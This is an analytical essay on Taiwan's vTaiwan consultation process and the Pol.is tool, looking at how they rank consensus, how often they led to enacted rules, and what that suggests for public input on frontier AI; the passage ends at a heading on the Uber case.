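# What vTaiwan's record shows about whether public consensus tools can shape binding rules on frontier AI

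## How vTaiwan and Pol.is work, and what counts as a binding rule

vTaiwan is an open consultation process in Taiwan. Volunteers run it, and it brings officials, interested groups and members of the public together, online and face to face, to discuss a policy question before the government settles what to do about it. Most of the questions have concerned the law of the digital economy, such as telework, online alcohol sales and ride-hailing apps. On some of them the volunteers used Pol.is, software in which people vote on each other's short statements and which then groups the voters by how they voted. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *vTaiwan*, describe the purpose as reaching "rough consensus" on national issues and crafting national digital legislation.

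Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies train. Those companies' decisions affect many people who have no say in them, and legislators struggle to keep pace. People therefore ask whether the public could help set the rules, and they often cite vTaiwan as an example of a method that already works.

vTaiwan's success can be judged by whether participants agreed, whether the government acted, and whether the agreement led to a legally enforceable rule. A consultation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Participants may agree on a principle that no ministry takes up, or a ministry may pass a regulation that it would have passed without a consultation.

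### From the Sunflower protests to a consultation site

In the spring of 2014, students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China that the government had negotiated behind closed doors. The protest became known as the Sunflower Movement. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") played a leading part and emerged with much more public credit than the government. Barry (2016) notes in *vTaiwan*, an early English-language account, that polls put confidence in the president barely above single digits.

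The government also had a more ordinary reason to look for help. In June 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister without a ministry, started a programme to adapt Taiwan's laws to the internet, and in July she invited each ministry to put forward at least one internet-related case for public consultation. These dates come from g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點*, the volunteers' working inventory of issues. The usual way of consulting did not suit such cases. Audrey Tang, a programmer who advised Tsai at the time, later explained that teleworkers had no union leader whom a ministry could invite, and that founders who registered their companies in the Cayman Islands had no association. The explanation appears in PDIS's *Interview with Congressional Quarterly* (2021), a transcript from the office Tang later ran.

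In December 2014 Tsai went to a g0v hackathon and asked the volunteers to build "a platform for rational discussion and deliberation of policy issues" that the whole country could use. They agreed, and the site opened in February 2015 with two topics, including a new legal form for closely held companies.

In 2016 Tang described having advised Tsai's programme in 2014 and 2015 and contributed to g0v and vTaiwan. On 1 October 2016 Tang became digital minister under a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, who shares a surname with the former minister. By Tang's account, the volunteers then received the passwords to the system and Tang no longer ran it. Tang remained responsible for getting the right officials to take part.

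### Four stages, and who decides at each

*CrowdLaw for Congress* (Noveck, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest description of who does what in vTaiwan. A government agency sponsors an issue and supplies the draft law or regulation it has in mind. Editors at the government-sponsored Science and Technology Law Institute put the material into a form outsiders can discuss. The g0v volunteers maintain the site and run the process, which has four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

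A proposal starts at the volunteers' open meeting on Wednesday evenings, where anyone present can suggest an issue. The group takes the issue to the agency with legal responsibility for the subject, which may accept, and so become accountable for it, or refuse. The process does not begin unless an agency accepts and a facilitator takes charge. vTaiwan's list of completed cases therefore contains only topics on which some part of the government was already willing to listen, so any success rate calculated from the list is based on a favourable selection of cases.

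At the opinion stage, the volunteers publish background documents, compile a glossary of difficult terms and send questionnaires to people with a stake in the issue, asking each of them to name others. They also open an online discussion, in which ministries have to answer questions within seven days. Pol.is is part of this stage. Each round of opinion-gathering lasts at least a month, and the volunteers may hold as many rounds as they like. Anyone can take part, including people who do not live in Taiwan. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) notes as a weakness that participants select themselves and are probably better off than the population as a whole. vTaiwan does not use random selection, in which organisers choose participants by lot so that they resemble the population. At the end, the volunteers write two reports for the agency, one with the raw data and one that interprets it.

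Reflection takes place face to face. The agency and the volunteers first decide whether they need another round of opinions. If not, they set the scope of the question and hold a consultation meeting for invited scholars, officials, company representatives and the most active online participants. Everyone else can watch the livestream and comment in its chat. A single facilitator has a fair amount of discretion over which comments seem insightful enough to raise in the meeting.

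In the last stage, which Noveck and colleagues call ratification and the volunteers call legislation, the two sides review the reports, the meeting transcript and what they take to be the rough consensus. The agency may then issue a guideline, policy or statement, often with a point-by-point explanation of why it is not proposing a law. Or it may draft a bill and send it to the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament.

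So the ministry can decline a topic at the start, and it writes the text at the end. The volunteers' own inventory records that in every case up to then, the government had written the final draft that went to parliament. vTaiwan's rules did not require this, but no outside group had yet drafted a bill. An earlier version of the procedure, in g0v's *vTaiwan外媒採訪常見QA*, a set of standard answers for foreign reporters, explicitly let the body that proposed a measure decide whether to keep drafting or finalise the text. That body's only firm obligation was to respond in writing to the specific proposals it had received.

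The volunteers did not see this as a defect. They told PNN, a news site of Taiwan's public broadcaster, that they had designed the process to help career officials reach decisions. In their view, officials often know how to solve a problem but avoid contentious subjects because they gain nothing from success and are blamed for failure. A transparent discussion with all the affected parties on record makes it safer for officials to act. On this view, vTaiwan is an aid to administrators, so it makes sense for them to keep drafting the rules.

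Not all cases go through every stage. When the government wanted quick legislation for a financial-technology "sandbox", which lets firms try out services that existing law does not cover, the organisers skipped the reflection stage. No written rule determines when a topic moves to the next stage; the community decides that by rough consensus too. A vTaiwan slide deck shows the path from question to opinion, convergence, draft and law, with a joking note in Chinese that roughly means "ideally".

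### A promise to act or explain

Accounts differ on how far vTaiwan bound the government. Barry wrote in 2016 that in the final phase the government "agrees to bind its action to points that reached consensus", or else explains point by point why those points are not yet feasible. According to Barry, Tsai had offered a consultation at the hackathon whose result would bind government decisions. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reported that the government had no obligation to heed the outcome. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to set vTaiwan up, called it "a tiger without teeth".

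The two descriptions are more similar than they look. In Barry's version, a ministry can keep the bargain by explaining itself, so it has a duty to respond with reasons but no duty to agree. In a broadcast interview that Barry quotes, Tsai promised less than Barry's summary suggests. The minister undertook to make sure that ministries replied to questions within seven days. Tsai also said that if a consensus formed online "then the issue is settled", but this could mean that the government would adopt the consensus or merely that no further meeting was needed. Noveck and colleagues report the hackathon offer as a commitment to participate and respond.

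No law backed the process in either case. In a January 2020 conversation with Noveck's research centre, the GovLab, Tang described "binding power" as something that Tsai used to hold and Tang now held (SayIt, 2020). A clause in a digital communications bill would have turned it into a legal requirement for the cabinet to respond, but parliament did not pass the bill. The binding power was therefore a minister's ability to convene other ministries and hold them to a political promise. It could lapse when the minister left, and it nearly did. No minister filled the role between May and October 2016, and Tang credits vTaiwan's survival in those months to members of parliament who pressed the premier to continue it. Barry reports that the premier declared in July 2016 that "all substantial national issues should go through a vTaiwan-like process", but this was a statement at an internal meeting,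 and a ministry could ignore it without breaking the law.

The case page *vTaiwan*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Pol.is, says that Tang's office runs the process and that agency staff must take part. Tang's accounts contradict the first claim and narrow the second. Since 2017 every ministry has had to appoint a participation officer, an official who handles engagement with the public, and this may be the duty the nonprofit meant. But in 2021 Tang told Congressional Quarterly that using the vTaiwan process and Pol.is was "not mandatory". As the minister in charge, Tang had good reason to make the arrangement sound strong, so this weaker description deserves more trust than the nonprofit's.

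### How Pol.is turns votes into a ranking

The first version of vTaiwan ran on an ordinary web forum, without an opinion map. Three volunteers moderated it full time and, by Barry's account, the number of people consulted averaged in the tens. Tang has explained that this procedure broke down over the ride-hailing company Uber because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group. The volunteers turned to Pol.is, a program that a small Seattle team had begun developing in 2012, but they did not use it in every case. The standard answers for reporters reserve the older drafting procedure for issues with well-defined parts and suggest Pol.is for issues without them. A vTaiwan result therefore can't be assumed to be a result of Pol.is.

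Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the software, describe the full method in *Polis*. A moderator writes a short prompt and usually a few opening statements. Each participant then sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Tang argues that trolls lose interest when nobody can answer them. But participants also cannot ask what a statement means or propose an amendment to it, so someone who half agrees has to write a rival statement and hope that others see it.

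Nobody has to vote on everything, so the order matters. The software draws the next statement at random, with weights. A statement's weight rises with the share of voters who agree with it, falls with the share who pass, and rises if the statement does much to separate participants from one another. New statements get a temporary boost, a factor of nine that shrinks towards one as votes come in. The software squares the product of these terms, which makes the favoured statements more likely still to appear. (vTaiwan's Uber consultation took place before the developers had added this feature.)

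The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because most people see only some of the statements. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who voted fewer than seven times because their votes provide too little data.

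Pol.is next compresses the table, because a hundred columns cannot be drawn on a screen. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the directions along which participants' votes differ most, and keeps the top two. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, near the people who voted similarly. Those who cast few votes would bunch in the middle, because averages fill most of their row, so the software multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

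The map's two dimensions can leave out most of the variation in votes. In the Uber consultation, the first captured 22 per cent and the second 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. This matters because the software forms its opinion groups from positions on the map. It uses k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The software tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row.

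Only now does the program look for agreement. For each statement and each group it estimates the chance that a member of the group would agree:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when votes are scarce, and a group that has not voted gets exactly one half. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score, though they do not count as disagreement anywhere else. The developers' documentation, The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, gives the same rule and the same reason, that even one small group united against a statement should be able to keep it from the top.

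To see what the multiplication does, suppose that 100 people fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and that all of them vote on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 78 | 2 | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

A wins a simple count of supporters, but B's Pol.is score is about four times as high because three quarters of each group support B, while only one in ten of the smaller group support A. This is a sensible result for a consultation seeking common ground. However, the score gives each member of a small group far more weight than each member of a large one, which is a choice about fairness rather than a finding about what the public wants.

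But a high score does not guarantee high agreement in every group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30, in which 60 of the 100 people approve of a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approves, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If instead all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the product rises to about 0.43, even though most of the large group does not support the statement. (The order is the same with the added 1 and 2, which make the figures 0.35 and 0.42.) Remesh, a rival platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so the evenly supported statement ranks higher there, with 0.60 against 0.43. Properly speaking, a "consensus statement" has high agreement in each group, and finding one requires checking the separate rates as well as the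 ranking.

Blair and colleagues' main complaint is that the score relies on one division of the participants, and a different division can change it completely. For example, if the votes on other statements had led the software to form two groups of 50, with 40 supporters of statement A in each, A would have scored 41/52 × 41/52, or about 0.62, with the same votes on A itself. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary significantly with the groups. Blair and colleagues propose measures that don't use fixed groups. These split the participants into those who approve and those who do not approve of each statement in turn, check how another statement fares on both sides of every split, and take the average. In their experiments, these measures held up much better than the Pol.is method when votes were missing, as they normally are on such platforms.

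Moderators also shape the outcome. They can reject statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and Small and colleagues concede that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators" to avoid bias. Statements submitted early collect more votes than late ones. The developers advise against using Pol.is for yes-or-no questions or for ranking options. This limits its use for writing rules, because the last steps tend to involve choices of that kind, such as which threshold to set or whether to require a licence or a notice. Pol.is works well earlier in the process, when people are still working out what they disagree about.

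### From no answer to an enforced rule

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that an authority can enforce against those it covers. Agreement among participants is not binding, however high it scores, and neither is a minister's promise. A consensus can stop at several stages before it becomes a rule that changes someone's conduct, and these stages can be ranked by legal force.

| Outcome | What has happened | Whom it binds |
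|---|---|---|
| No answer | The authority does not reply to the result | Nobody |
| Reasoned answer | The authority accepts or rejects the points and gives its reasons | Nobody, though a duty to respond may have obliged the authority to answer |
| Guideline | The authority publishes advice or a policy with no penalty behind it | Nobody in law |
| Draft bill | The government sends a text to parliament | Nobody yet |
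| Enacted rule | Parliament passes a statute, or an authority issues a regulation or order under powers it already has | Those it covers |
| Enforced rule | An authority or court applies the rule to somebody who has not complied | Those it covers, in practice as well as on paper |

Binding rules begin at the fifth row. A case can skip earlier rows, since a ministry that already has the power to regulate can go straight from a consultation to a regulation. The organisers say 80 per cent of the cases reached "decisive government action", but this is vTaiwan's own category, which is much looser and can cover anything from a guideline or a draft to an enacted law.

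The vTaiwan consultation on online alcohol sales shows that public agreement and prompt government action do not always produce a binding rule. About 450 people took part in the consultation, which began in March 2016. They agreed on a restricted scheme with a handful of approved sellers, payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores. By late April the government had put their suggestions into a bill and sent it to parliament. According to MIT Technology Review, a new administration took office the next month and withdrew all the bills that were awaiting approval. The alcohol bill never became law, and the existing rules stayed in place.

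An outcome low on the ladder can still be what participants wanted. Tang recalled in 2020 that the participants in the cyberbullying discussion met and concluded that no new law was needed. Enacted rules can also loosen restrictions. The financial-technology sandbox act, which vTaiwan (2023) lists among its accomplishments, lets companies do things that the law did not previously allow. It is therefore a poor guide to what happens when participants agree that companies should stop doing something, or pay for it.

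An enacted rule is evidence of vTaiwan's influence only if the agreement led to the rule, and the order of events cannot establish that by itself. Agencies often brought their own drafts to the process. If the final text matches the agency's first draft, the consultation may have added little beyond support. Better evidence would be a provision that appears in both the consensus statements and the law but was absent from the draft. The match also has to be fairly specific. In the Uber consultation, one of the statements that won almost universal approval was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, and nearly any regulation could be said to fulfil that.

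By design, vTaiwan leaves the step from draft bill to enacted rule to parliament. Tang told the GovLab that the process covers discovering and defining a problem, and that it leaves approval to parliament to avoid competing with elected representatives for legitimacy. When Congressional Quarterly asked whether large companies had channels that ordinary citizens lack, Tang replied that they could lobby members of parliament, but that special access gave them no advantage at the earlier stage, when people were only setting the agenda. That is a fair point about agenda-setting, but it also means that a company that loses the argument in the consultation can try again in parliament, where the participants' consensus has no formal standing.

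## What the 80 per cent figure counts

vTaiwan's organisers say that about 80 per cent of the issues they handled led to decisive government action. They first published a version of this figure in early 2017 and have repeated it since with larger totals, but without a list of the cases they count as successes. It is easy to read the figure as a rate of law-making. An outside count from the same period suggests that only about half of the issues had changed a law or regulation by then.

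### From 16 of 19 to 80 per cent of "more than 28"

The earliest version of the figure is the last milestone listed in the volunteers' inventory, *vTaiwan 議題盤點*. By January 2017, sixteen of the nineteen topics vTaiwan had discussed, or 84 per cent, had contributed to "decisive government action". The page's edit marks attribute this line to Audrey Tang, who had then been digital minister for three months. The other main editor of the milestones was Shu-Yang Lin, and both later co-wrote *vTaiwan*, the 2018 study by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues. The people who did the counting knew the cases well, but they also had an interest in a generous definition of success, which the inventory does not define.

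In August 2018 MIT Technology Review cited vTaiwan's website for a total of 26 cases and a success rate of 80 per cent, or about 21 successes. In December 2023 the website gave the same rate for "more than 28" cases, or about 23 successes if the total was 29. The rate held steady partly because few of the cases were new. Seven topics joined the list in the nineteen months after January 2017, but perhaps as few as three in the next five years, as ministries used the process less. The 2023 figure therefore mostly reflects what happened between 2015 and 2018.

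The wording has changed more than the number. In 2017 the topics were said to have "contributed" to government action, whereas the 2023 website says they "have led to" it. The later claim is stronger, because a consultation can contribute to a law that a ministry was preparing anyway without having led to it. The website offers no new evidence for the stronger claim.

The total is also less certain than it looks. The inventory has a heading for "missing" issues, under which the volunteers tried to work out what belonged to vTaiwan. One entry is a package of five bills on digital convergence (the merging of telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet), which the National Communications Commission had proposed and Tang had put on a separate website. Another is a reform of the law on lawyers, which the Judicial Reform Foundation, a civic group, had proposed and discussed on its own site.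 One note is a question about whether issues that never appeared on the vTaiwan site count as the volunteers' work. Because there are only nineteen topics, adding one failure to the list, or removing one, changes the rate by four or five percentage points.

The figure also depends on how broadly a "topic" is defined. 陳 (2016), in *我國公共政策網路參與機制之研究*, a thesis proposal at National Taiwan University, counted more than 300 discussion topics on the same platform by the spring of 2016, along with nine online consultation meetings. The organisers' topics were evidently much larger than discussion threads, but five convergence bills could reasonably count as one topic or five.

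### How many of the issues had changed a rule

A second count comes from *開放政府觀察報告* (李 and 曾, 2017), a review of open government in Taiwan by the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese nonprofit that supports open-source projects. It counted 18 issues by the end of 2016. Half had ended in changed laws or detailed rules, and the rest were still before the cabinet or being drafted.

This count gives 50 per cent and the organisers' gives 84, though the two are about a month apart. The difference is probably that 李 and 曾 counted finished rules, while the organisers counted government activity. Poor access to information is an unlikely reason, since 李 and 曾 thank the vTaiwan team for its help. If both lists cover the same issues, give or take one, then nine issues had led to a rule change by the end of 2016, and ten at most by January. At least six of the organisers' sixteen successes would then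 have fallen short of a rule change, reaching only a stage such as a draft or a bill awaiting a vote.

There is an argument for counting drafts, because vTaiwan hands an issue over once the responsible agency has decided what to do, and its volunteers cannot make a cabinet approve a bill or a parliament pass one. A count of drafts therefore measures the part of the work that the process was meant to influence. But a reader who wants to know how often consultations produce enforceable rules needs a count of those rules, and the organisers' phrase does not make clear that the two counts differ.

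Tang once gave a much stricter count: "six laws in total". Five covered closely held companies, online tax, UberX (Uber's service with private cars), financial technology and cybersecurity. The sixth was the new company law, "if you count that". Tang left out an act on drones because it was still going through the vTaiwan process.

The transcript of this remark is undated, but its contents narrow the range. Consultation on the financial-technology and company laws began in August 2016, and the inventory's milestones up to January 2017 do not show either law as passed, so Tang must have spoken after that month. By August 2018 MIT Technology Review was describing the financial-technology act as already passed, so the list fits best with the 2018 total of 26 cases. On that assumption, 23 per cent of the cases had produced a law.

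Even this count includes more than statutes, since it covers UberX, where the government adopted regulations. Yet it leaves out a regulation on crowdfunding and an official licence for government data, both of which came out of vTaiwan topics. Adding those two would bring the total to eight of 26, or 31 per cent.

| Who counted | Date | Issues | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
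| 李 and 曾 | End of 2016 | 18 | 9 with changed laws or detailed rules | 50% |
| The inventory | January 2017 | 19 | 16 with "decisive government action" | 84% |
| vTaiwan's website, as reported by MIT Technology Review | August 2018 | 26 | About 21 with "decisive government action" | 80% |
| Tang | Probably about 2018 | 26, if so | 6 laws | 23% |
| vTaiwan's website | December 2023 | More than 28 | About 23 with "some decisive government action" | 80% |

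### Which issues became rules, and with which tool

Together, these sources name about twenty issues, though for several they record only that a discussion took place. The table below places the better-documented ones on the ladder from no answer to an enforced rule. "Web forum" means the discussion site that vTaiwan ran before it adopted Pol.is. Audiences use Sli.do to submit questions and vote on them.

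| Issue | Who brought it or drafted it | Tool | Highest step on record | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity crowdfunding | Government | Web forum | Enacted rule (regulation) | April 2015 |
| Closely held companies | Government; a law institute and a professor wrote the draft | Web forum | Enacted rule (statute) | June 2015 |
| Government data and its licence | Government, with civic groups as co-writers of the licence | Web forum at first | Enacted rule (order to cabinet agencies) | November 2015 |
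| UberX | Not stated | Pol.is | Enacted rule (regulation) | Consultation from July 2015 |
| Tax on online trade | Not stated | Not stated | Enacted rule, on Tang's list | "Finalised" by November 2017 |
| Online alcohol sales | Ministry of Finance | Not stated, perhaps Pol.is | Draft bill, later withdrawn | April 2016 |
| Digital convergence | National Communications Commission | Separate website | Draft bills | May 2016 |
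| Financial-technology sandbox | Government | Sli.do | Enacted rule (statute) | By August 2018 |
| Company law rewrite | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Sli.do | Enacted rule, on Tang's list | After January 2017 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Volunteers | Pol.is | None on record | Survey in June and July 2017 |
| Law on lawyers | Judicial Reform Foundation | The foundation's own site | None on record | Not stated |

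Pol.is has a small place in this record. The inventory lists UberX, in July 2015, as the first case to use it. By then the financial regulator had issued the crowdfunding rule, and parliament had passed the closely held company law. The data licence followed in November, but the volunteers had opened that topic in March. The inventory lists the purpose of Pol.is in the Uber case as "stakeholder discovery", or finding out who has an interest in the matter and what they think. It lists the same purpose for Sli.do in the financial-technology and company-law cases.

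vTaiwan certainly used Pol.is on only two of the issues in the table, UberX and the intimate-image case. Online alcohol sales may have been a third, since MIT Technology Review quotes Colin Megill, a co-founder of Pol.is, on how quickly the parties came to agree, but the article does not state which software they used. The record of Pol.is on these issues is therefore one set of regulations, one survey with no known legal result and possibly one withdrawn bill. vTaiwan's website reports that it also used Pol.is in 2023 for an OpenAI project, but that project sought guiding principles for AI, not a change in Taiwanese law. The 80 per cent figure covers vTaiwan as a whole, so using it as evidence for Pol.is credits the software with laws that the volunteers and ministries worked out on a web forum.

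The closely held company law is the best-known early success. Such a company has few shareholders, who usually cannot sell their shares freely. The form suits founders who want outside money without losing control. At the hackathon in December 2014, Jaclyn Tsai, then the minister in charge of internet law, asked the volunteers whether founders could avoid setting up their companies in the Cayman Islands. 陳 dates the start of the discussion to 7 January 2015, a few weeks before the site's official opening, and the final vote in parliament to 15 June, a little over five months later. The parties in parliament agreed on the law.

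Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists it among vTaiwan's achievements on its page *vTaiwan*, as "a crowdsourced bill successfully passed through parliament". According to the inventory, however, the Science and Technology Law Institute, which also edited material for the site, supplied the draft with the law professor Shao Ching-ping, on a ministry's commission. The volunteers broadcast a working-group meeting on drafts in March 2015, so participants may well have changed some of the wording. But none of these sources identifies a clause that participants wrote, so "crowdsourced" is a stronger description than the evidence supports.

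The government-data case comes closer to shared authorship. The National Development Council, a cabinet planning body, wrote the licence together with open-data volunteers. The licence lets anyone reuse official data for any purpose and pass it on under other licences, and agencies cannot revoke the permission. In 2017 Open Knowledge International, which maintains a widely used definition of open data, recognised it as one of the few national licences to meet that definition. But as 李 and 曾 explain, the licence rests on administrative rules, not a statute, so it covers only agencies under the cabinet and not Taiwan's other four branches of government. Some open-data advocates wanted a statute for this reason, and the justice ministry had tried and failed to write open data into the freedom-of-information law. Here the government agreed to bind part of itself, which is much easier than binding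 a company that objects.

The other early rules do not show a company giving way either. The company law offers founders an optional type of company, and the crowdfunding rule, like the sandbox act, mainly lets firms do something new. The tax, Uber and cybersecurity cases are more relevant to frontier AI because they put duties on firms, but these sources give little detail on the tax and cybersecurity laws beyond their names.

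Unusually, the volunteers themselves chose the topic of intimate images. They agreed that sharing such images without consent was an urgent problem and ran a Pol.is survey on it from 7 June to 21 July 2017. The online survey let victims contribute without exposing themselves in a public meeting. vTaiwan's website lists the case among its accomplishments but describes only the survey, not any action by an authority. The reform of the law on lawyers, the other issue in the table that came from outside government, also has no recorded legal result. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the suspicion that the government's prior interest explains much of the success elsewhere.

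### What happened to online alcohol sales

The alcohol case is the clearest example of a consultation that counts as a success or a failure depending on when it is judged. Around 2011, Taiwan's finance ministry decided to legalise online alcohol sales. It opened talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce companies and social groups, some of which feared that children could easily buy alcohol online. By late 2015 the talks had made no progress, and officials and activists decided to try vTaiwan.

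The online consultation opened in early March 2016, with a draft from the Taxation Administration, part of the finance ministry. Within weeks the 450 or so participants had settled on their scheme of approved sellers, card payment and collection at convenience stores. Collection in person addressed the worry about children, because a shop assistant would see each buyer. Megill told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately". He said the two sides had never been able to engage with each other's ideas, and turned out to be willing to give each other most of what they wanted.

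According to 李 and 曾, the bill that went to parliament in late April had priority status for that session. They cite a news report dated 17 June 2016 for the new cabinet's withdrawal of the bill.

Accounts differ on why the alcohol bill was withdrawn. MIT Technology Review describes a general withdrawal of pending bills, which observers attributed to the new president's wish to set a different agenda from the last president's. If that is right, the bill was not withdrawn because of its content. 李 and 曾 treat the case in one passage as proof that party politics still outranks deliberation, but in another they write that the bill stalled because the subject was too controversial. The headline of the report they cite calls the withdrawal a major change of policy on online alcohol sales.

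If the bill was lost in a general withdrawal of bills, the 450 participants may have found a compromise that wider society would have accepted. If it was lost because it was controversial, they had agreed among themselves without convincing more influential opponents. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, but a general withdrawal explains only why the bill was lost in 2016. A cabinet that considered the dispute resolved could have sent a similar bill back the following year.

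No such change has become law. Taipei City Government's *菸酒管理法* (2017), the official text of the Tobacco and Alcohol Administration Act, still forbids the sale of alcohol by vending machine, mail order, "electronic shopping" or any other method that cannot establish the buyer's age (Article 30). Under Article 55, a seller who breaks the ban faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 New Taiwan dollars and can be fined again for each further violation. Parliament last amended the act in December 2017, a year and a half after the withdrawal. It changed only Articles 57 and 59, on confiscation and the date of entry into force, and left the online ban in place.

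The ban was still in place in June 2026, when AmCham Taiwan's *2026 retail position paper* (2026) asked the government to relax it. The American Chamber of Commerce wants a pilot scheme in one municipality, followed by exceptions to Article 30 for businesses whose age checks meet an official standard. The model it describes combines online document checks with an in-person check at delivery, similar to the convenience-store scheme that vTaiwan participants had worked out ten years earlier. Because the chamber speaks for retailers, its confidence in age-verification technology should be discounted somewhat, but it would have no reason to ask for exceptions if the ban had been lifted.

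The organisers allowed for three failures in their count but did not name them, so it is unknown whether the alcohol case is one of their sixteen successes. Others have counted it as a success. Nesta's list of achievements includes "the resolution of a disagreement between civil society activists" over alcohol sales, and the same MIT Technology Review article that reports that the bill died also mentions alcohol among the regulations that vTaiwan inspired.

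Some of vTaiwan's builders would not accept such a generous standard. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, told the magazine that "the end goal is legislation". Kao thought that if the government ignores recommendations, as it did with alcohol, people might come to see the process as "openwashing", a show of openness without substance.

### Why the rate cannot show that vTaiwan made the difference

Even if the organisers published their list and every case on it was an enacted rule, the list would not show what the consultations had achieved, because nobody knows how many of the rules would have appeared without them.

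This worry has a practical basis in how issues reached vTaiwan. Jaclyn Tsai had invited the ministries to supply the cases, so most were laws that some part of the government already thought out of date. According to the inventory, the drafts also came mainly from the ministries, which sometimes hired outside experts. For example, a constitutional court justice drafted a law on using business assets as security for loans. A ministry that has gone to this trouble probably means to legislate, so one would expect many of its drafts to become rules after almost any consultation.

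The prior commitment is clear in individual cases. The government wanted the financial-technology sandbox so quickly that the organisers skipped vTaiwan's face-to-face stage. In the data case, 李 and 曾 trace the cooperation between open-data volunteers and officials on rules and licences back to about 2012, before vTaiwan existed. The volunteers may have improved both results, but at least one would very likely have happened without them.

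A determined minister could also produce both a lively consultation and a new law. 李 and 曾 conclude that vTaiwan depended heavily on the backing of Jaclyn Tsai and then of Tang. In *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, the finished version of 陳's thesis, Chen (陳's romanised name) reports that most vTaiwan participants were at ease with the internet and approved of Tsai's sense of responsibility for the process, and that they were therefore more willing to take part and reached consensus easily. If the minister's commitment both encouraged people to agree and pushed bills through the cabinet, agreement and legislation would occur together even if one had no effect on the other.

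Separating these influences would require a group of similar issues that did not go through vTaiwan. Tsai's office could have collected all the cases that ministries proposed in reply to the 2014 invitation and drawn lots to decide which went to vTaiwan and which went through the usual hearings and expert meetings. The lottery would have spread the easy cases and the favoured ones roughly evenly between the groups. After two years, say, researchers could have checked how many cases in each group had become rules and how far the final texts had moved from the first drafts.

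It is too late for a lottery, but a weaker comparison is still possible. Each vTaiwan case could be paired with a bill on a similarly difficult subject that the same ministry drafted at about the same time and handled in the usual way. Issues that an agency refused to take to vTaiwan would be a poor substitute for these bills, since the refusal may show that the agency did not want to legislate.

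Even a well-chosen comparison would be limited by the small number of cases. If 20 issues went through vTaiwan and 16 became rules, while 20 similar issues went through the ordinary procedure and 12 did, the rates would be 80 and 60 per cent. But if vTaiwan made no difference and the 28 successes fell at random among the 40 issues, a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, would still appear about 30 per cent of the time. vTaiwan has handled so few issues that only a very large effect on the number of rules could be distinguished from chance. Studying individual cases closely is therefore likely to be more informative than calculating a better percentage.

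### Whether the consultations changed what the rules say

Defenders of vTaiwan can grant that ministries chose the issues and would have legislated on many of them anyway, and still have a good reply. They can argue that the process broke deadlocks between parties who had stopped listening to each other, and that it led to better rules. A count of enacted laws would miss any improvement in the rules, because it counts good and bad laws equally.

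The alcohol case is the most detailed example of a broken deadlock in these sources, but it supports only part of the claim. Four years of talks had produced nothing, and a few weeks of online discussion produced a bill. The contrast is striking, even allowing for Megill's interest in praising a process that uses his company's software. But the parties to the original talks were merchants, online retailers and social groups, whereas the 450 online participants were self-selected. There is no record of how many of the original objectors took part or how many accepted the compromise, and later events give some reason to doubt that the most determined objectors accepted it.

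The best evidence on the content of rules is the equity crowdfunding regulation of April 2015. Equity crowdfunding lets a company sell small amounts of shares to many people over the internet, and the regulator has to decide how much a company may raise this way, or the amount above which stricter requirements apply. The inventory sorts vTaiwan's drafts by origin. It lists texts from ministries and the law institute, then gives one example of content from the online participants, the threshold for the amount raised. It records that the responsible authority adopted a suggestion from the online consultation.

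A threshold is specific enough to be good evidence of influence, provided that the commenter's figure differed from the one in the government's draft.

But the inventory does not show this. It does not give the threshold in the government's draft or the one in the final regulation, and it does not identify the comment. It also records that the law institute advised on the crowdfunding rules, so the new figure might have come from the institute or from the comment. Anyone with access to the draft, the forum posts and the regulation could compare them in an afternoon. Until someone does, the threshold is a plausible example supported only by the account of the people who ran the process, and they give no other example of this kind.

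If the comparison bears them out, the suggestion came through a web forum, where people could ask questions and argue over a number, before vTaiwan had begun to use Pol.is. This fits the advice of Pol.is's developers, who discourage using it to choose between options. There is also no sign that the participants had reached a consensus on the figure. The example would show that a member of the public had a good idea and that the regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, was willing to take it up. Ordinary consultations can achieve this too, if officials read the replies with an open mind. The commission remained free to keep its own figure, though vTaiwan's procedure would then have required it to reply to the commenter in writing.

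## The Uber case: a public consensus meets one powerful company

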